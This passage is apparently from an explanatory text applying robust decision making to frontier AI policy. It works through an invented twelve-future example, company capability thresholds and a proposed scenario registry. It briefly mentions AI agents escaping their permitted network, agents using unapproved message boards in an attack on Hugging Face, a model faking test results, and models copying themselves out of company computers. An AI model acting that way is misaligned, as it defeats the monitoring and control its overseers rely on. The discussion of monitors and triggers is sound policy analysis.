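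Helgeson illustrates a related method with Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. A new runway will certainly make more noise, so the plan includes money for insulation from the start. The main airline might move its hub to Paris, so the airport attracts other airlines as a hedge. Planners also monitor emissions, and a rise of more than 10% triggers higher landing fees for dirtier aircraft.

Choosing how sensitive to make a trigger means choosing which mistakes to risk. In Bloom's simulations of the Colorado River, when triggers started new projects earlier, fewer futures had water shortages, but the projects could cost more.

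### Twelve futures for one AI model

A small invented analysis shows how the full method would treat the government's choice. It keeps the same numbers of lives saved and varies three things:

- The risk of catastrophe under free permission is 1 in 1 million, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000.
- The safeguards work and leave a quarter of the risk, or they work badly and leave nine-tenths.
- Competitors also stop after a halt, or they carry on and half the original risk remains.

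This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 futures. An option succeeds in a future if its expected result is within 50,000 lives of the best option's.

| Option | Successes at 1 in 1 million | Successes at 1 in 100,000 | Successes at 1 in 10,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 8 of 12 |
| Permit under conditions | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Halt | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 12 |

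The conditions policy fails only in the two futures where the risk is 1 in 10,000 and the safeguards work badly. The obvious revision is to add a trigger that halts the model if outside testers defeat the safeguards. The trigger fixes both failures, but it also halts the model in four futures where the risk is low enough that continuing would have been better. The number of futures in which the policy succeeds therefore falls to 8, so the trigger makes the policy worse by this count. It is still an improvement when judged by largest regret, because it cuts the worst shortfall from 560,000 lives to 196,000.

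A better trigger would require both defeated safeguards and evidence that the model is dangerous enough to matter. If it always worked in time, the plan would succeed in all 12 futures. In the most demanding future, the plan succeeds only if the trigger works at least about 91% of the time.

### Three objections

Counting futures implicitly treats them as equally likely, which is an assumption about probability that no one has defended. If the analyst had used risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the halt would have succeeded in 9 futures, conditions in 4 and free permission in none. In real studies, experts usually set the upper and lower limits for each uncertainty, and their choice of limits can decide the result in the same way.

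Supporters of the method can answer that, besides giving a count, they can report the threshold at which the best choice changes, as Bloom did with his figure of 30%, and let people debate which side of it the world is on. This is a good answer, but it makes the method closer to the break-even calculations used with expected value than its supporters sometimes suggest.

The method also protects a plan only against dangers that someone included in the model. In an early study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, David Robalino and Robert Lempert tested policies in 1,611 futures, then had a computer search for further futures that would overturn their conclusion. The search found none, but it could vary only the model's 30 inputs. Ziosi and colleagues think the methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI are immature, partly because what an AI model can do depends on the tools and software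 around it.

Triggers that respond to results offer some protection against unforeseen causes. A fall in Lake Mead's water level sets off the same measures whether the cause is drought, a leak or rising demand. A rule that suspends any AI agent found outside its permitted network applies even if nobody predicted how the agent would get out. But such triggers don't help against a harm that gives no sign until it is irreversible.

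Finally, hedging can lose more than it saves. On the Colorado River, a plan to build everything at once wasted money in wet futures. In the AI example, imposing conditions means 40,000 fewer lives are saved, but if the risk is 1 in 1 million, even safeguards that work prevent only 6,000 expected deaths. Triggers that loosen the rules can reduce these losses, provided officials use them as readily as triggers that tighten the rules.

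Helgeson defends the approach on different grounds. Decision theorists usually start with a finished table of options, circumstances and outcomes, and argue about how to choose from it. He thinks that under deep uncertainty, much of the difficulty lies in making the table. The most useful result from the 12 futures was an addition to the table, a better option found by searching for failures. The score of 10 out of 12 was less useful because it depends on invented numbers.

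Helgeson also warns that an analysis built around one favoured plan divides up the world according to what matters for that plan, which may be unfair to the others. Analysts can repeat the analysis starting from each option. For AI, that would mean examining when a halt fails as carefully as when conditions fail.

### Company thresholds as triggers

AI companies already have plans of this kind. Their safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises to add safeguards or stop. These promises are often called if-then commitments. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as an effective use of triggers inside each company.

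The companies have also loosened these commitments under competitive pressure. Mengesha notes that Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready, arguing that a pause by one careful company could let less careful ones set the pace.

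That argument has some merit. In the 12 futures, a halt does worse than conditions when competitors carry on and the safeguards work, so a plan can reasonably respond to what competitors do. But these clauses relax the rules when more than one company has a dangerous model, whereas the rules for a river become stricter as the water falls. Mengesha says Anthropic's clause is the right kind of mechanism, open and conditional, but is used to weaken a commitment.

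A trigger can also fire without stopping anything, as when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI adapted by strengthening the safeguards, but it chose that response itself and judged whether it was enough.

### Can a trigger work in time?

A reservoir takes years to empty and anyone can read its level, but the attack on Hugging Face developed in about three days. The agents' earlier use of unapproved message boards could have triggered a response only if OpenAI had been watching for it and had decided beforehand what to do. Tests before release can't replace this kind of monitoring, especially if a model can fake its results.

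Agreeing on a trigger is difficult because, as Mengesha points out, false alarms damage trust and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up. Some cases would also fall between the existing categories. For example, current company policies have no explicit response to a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but cannot improve itself, or to a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems.

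Ziosi and colleagues describe established risk management as setting the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. The timing matters for triggers because a company that has already paid to train a model has a strong reason to interpret a borderline result generously. Even a threshold written in advance leaves room for this if it uses a word like "significant" instead of a number.

Once the trigger is met, an automatic rule can suspend a test run within seconds, with little disruption if the alarm proves false. Withdrawing a model that millions of people use is harder, and companies will want time to check the alarm first. It therefore makes sense to let weak evidence set off brief measures that disrupt little, and to require stronger evidence for lasting ones. This works only if the brief measures contain the danger while people investigate.

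### Planning for failure together

Mengesha is mainly concerned with how organisations coordinate when prevention fails. A serious incident could involve AI companies, cloud providers, electricity networks and several government agencies. If none of them knows what the others will do, they may not have a serious conversation until the crisis has begun. Uncertainty can make this worse. In experiments based on climate change, groups whose members have to contribute money to avoid a disaster tend to stop cooperating when they don't know how much is needed.

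He proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". An independent panel would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. It might find, for example, that a company expects its cloud provider to shut down runaway agents, but the provider would wait for a court order. Organisations could post bonds that they would lose if the conditions in their plan were met and they did nothing.

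Other fields have parts of such a system. International health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks by a deadline, and the nuclear industry has a common scale for describing accidents. Those fields had decades to build trust, and their incidents are easier to classify. Nobody has tested the registry for AI, and companies could file plans that look good but can't be carried out, though regular exercises would expose some of these. Even without bonds, it would help to know before an emergency what others intend to do.

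### When the approach would recommend a halt

Robust decision making generally favours the government permitting frontier AI under conditions, with triggers for stopping it. This approach keeps most of the benefits if the danger is small and lets the government stop if the danger grows. The recommendation depends on the triggers working before the harm becomes irreversible.

A trigger would be useless if a catastrophe could begin during training before any test gave a warning, if nobody had the legal power to stop the model, or if the developer could explain away every alarm. The government would then have to compare a halt with conditions alone. A halt is the more robust choice when the plausible risks are high, as in the version of the 12 futures where it succeeded in nine. As with the other two approaches, its advantage is smaller if competitors carry on.

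A halt chosen this way would have its own triggers, including one that ends it. The government could require independent testers to plant dangerous behaviour in models and see whether the monitoring catches it. The monitoring would have to catch 32 planted cases in a row to show with 95% confidence that it works at least 91% of the time, the rate the example required. The result would be convincing only if the planted cases resembled the behaviour of a model trying not to be caught.
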